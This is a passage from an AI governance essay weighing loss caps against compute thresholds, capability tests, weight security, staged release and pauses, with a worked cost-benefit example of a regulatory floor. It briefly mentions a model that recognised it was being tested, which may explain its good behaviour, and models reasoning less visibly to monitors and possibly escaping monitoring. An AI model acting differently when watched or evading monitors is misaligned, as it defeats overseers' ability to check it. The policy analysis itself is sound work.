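This is weak support, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour. The comparison also varies the pretrained model and keeps the later training much the same, whereas the objection is about developers adding more reinforcement learning to a smaller model.

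Leaving loss uncapped also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the models used as monitors will also improve. Pachocki's milestone addresses the same problem, so a limit would at least keep the problem from getting worse while researchers looked for a replacement.

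### Kaplan's alternative

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Kaplan's article publicly so far. Kaplan's own proposal keeps loss as an early warning and adds other measurements:

- the capability score of the finished model;
- tests of whether it can escape monitoring;
- how much AI speeds up the company's research, and how far people are still involved.

Outside evaluators working inside the companies would test models before release. A company would also wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing such a wait, lasting 14 days.

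These measurements would detect gains like o3's, and most would be harder to distort. But they depend on evaluations, which can miss capabilities and may come from the company itself. A combined rule could require a company to stop if either its loss or its capability score crossed a limit. The company would then have to manipulate both to carry on.

Neither proposal would stop companies from discovering better methods while they waited. If OpenAI's loss could have kept falling at the recent rate during a six-month limit, lifting the limit would allow an immediate drop of about 0.08, half the total improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Someone could also steal the unused methods and give them to a company outside the agreement. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on training methods as well. They still support a loss limit without that restriction, because it would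 provide more time and companies could improve the standard later.

### Which duties could depend on scale alone

A cap is the most drastic duty a law could attach to scale. Milder ones already exist:

| Duty | Existing law | Published proposal or company practice |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | EU AI Act, for models in the systemic-risk class | Anthropic's framework, above 10^25 FLOP for large developers |
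| Notify the government | EU AI Act above 10^25; formerly the US order above 10^26 | Quarterly notices in the 2024 US proposed rule |
| Give outsiders access | The European Commission can test models | Independent evaluators in the EU Code of Practice and Anthropic's framework |
| Release in stages | None in the EU Act, the US order or SB 53 | Anthropic's 14-day wait, for internal research only |
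| Stop training at a limit | None in the EU Act, the US order or SB 53 | Pachocki's limits; a compute limit in a draft international agreement |

A fixed rule suits protection against theft particularly well. A developer cannot take back stolen weights if a later evaluation shows that the model is dangerous, so it has to protect the weights before anyone knows the result. In the EU, however, an accepted rebuttal removes the duty to protect them.

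Notification requires little of developers and gives officials time to prepare, but does not itself make a model safer. Outside access provides a second opinion when the developer's evaluation may be wrong. The EU Code's exception for models similar to a safe one weakens this protection because it relies on the earlier evaluation of the safe model.

Staged release, which gives a model to a small group before everyone else, can reveal problems that tests missed while the developer can still withdraw the model. Koessler and colleagues would not use compute to decide whether a release may go ahead, but a short compulsory delay restricts developers much less than a ban.

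The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote the draft agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, so DeepSeek's V4-Pro would be about nine times over the limit. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that the effect of compute used after pretraining is uncertain, which is Kaplan's first objection applied to compute.

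Anthropic has also paused voluntarily. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as writing that the company delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. As in Pachocki's proposal, the company held back a model before anyone could evaluate it, but here the company set the standard itself and can decide when it has met that standard.

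A law could also use loss to trigger these milder duties instead of a ban. That would cover efficient models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Developers would also have less reason to manipulate their loss or switch to riskier training, because the consequences of crossing the threshold would be less severe.

### A low-risk verdict with a floor beneath it

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and its evaluators conclude that the risk is low. The law requires max(f(R), g(C)), where f(R) depends on the assessed risk and g(C) applies to every model above 10^26. Since AI safeguards have no common unit, the law takes the stricter requirement separately for each duty. All the figures are invented:

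| Duty | f(R), risk assessed as low | g(C) | What the law requires | f(R), risk assessed as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight security, yearly spending | $4 million | $12 million | $12 million | $24 million |
| Limited release | None | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |

If each week of delay costs $3 million, the floor adds $20 million in costs in the first year, with $8 million for security and $12 million for the delay. If the evaluation was right, the developer has spent that money and users have waited a month for almost no benefit.

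If the evaluation was wrong, the floor provides some of the protection the model should have had. A correct assessment would have added $56 million of safeguards, so the floor makes up a little over a third of the shortfall. Say the dangerous model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $50 billion, and the floor reduces that chance to 1.2%. The expected saving is $400 million. The floor is then worth its cost if the chance that the evaluation was wrong is above 5%:

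$20 million ÷ $400 million = 5%

Whether the floor is worthwhile depends on how many dangerous models the tests catch. In the earlier example, one model in ten was dangerous. The weak tests caught 20% of the dangerous ones, which left an 8% chance that a model that passed was dangerous, so the floor is worthwhile. The strong tests left only a 0.6% chance, so the floor wastes money on average. It breaks even when the tests catch about 53% of dangerous models.

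The floor also reduces the reward for a dishonest evaluation, as in Blum's model of banks. With the floor, the developer of a dangerous model saves $36 million by reporting a low risk, instead of $56 million.

A cap is harder to justify for the same model. A six-month halt costs $78 million at $3 million a week, and it helps only if monitoring improves in the meantime. If better monitoring would halve the 2% chance of catastrophe, halting a dangerous model would save an expected $500 million, so the halt is worth its cost only if the chance that the evaluation was wrong is above about 16%. Even with the weak tests, that chance is only 8%. But if three models in ten were dangerous at the next level of scale, it would be 26% with the same tests, and the cap would be worth its cost. A legislator using these figures would require security and a short delay at 10^26 FLOP and set any cap considerably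 higher.
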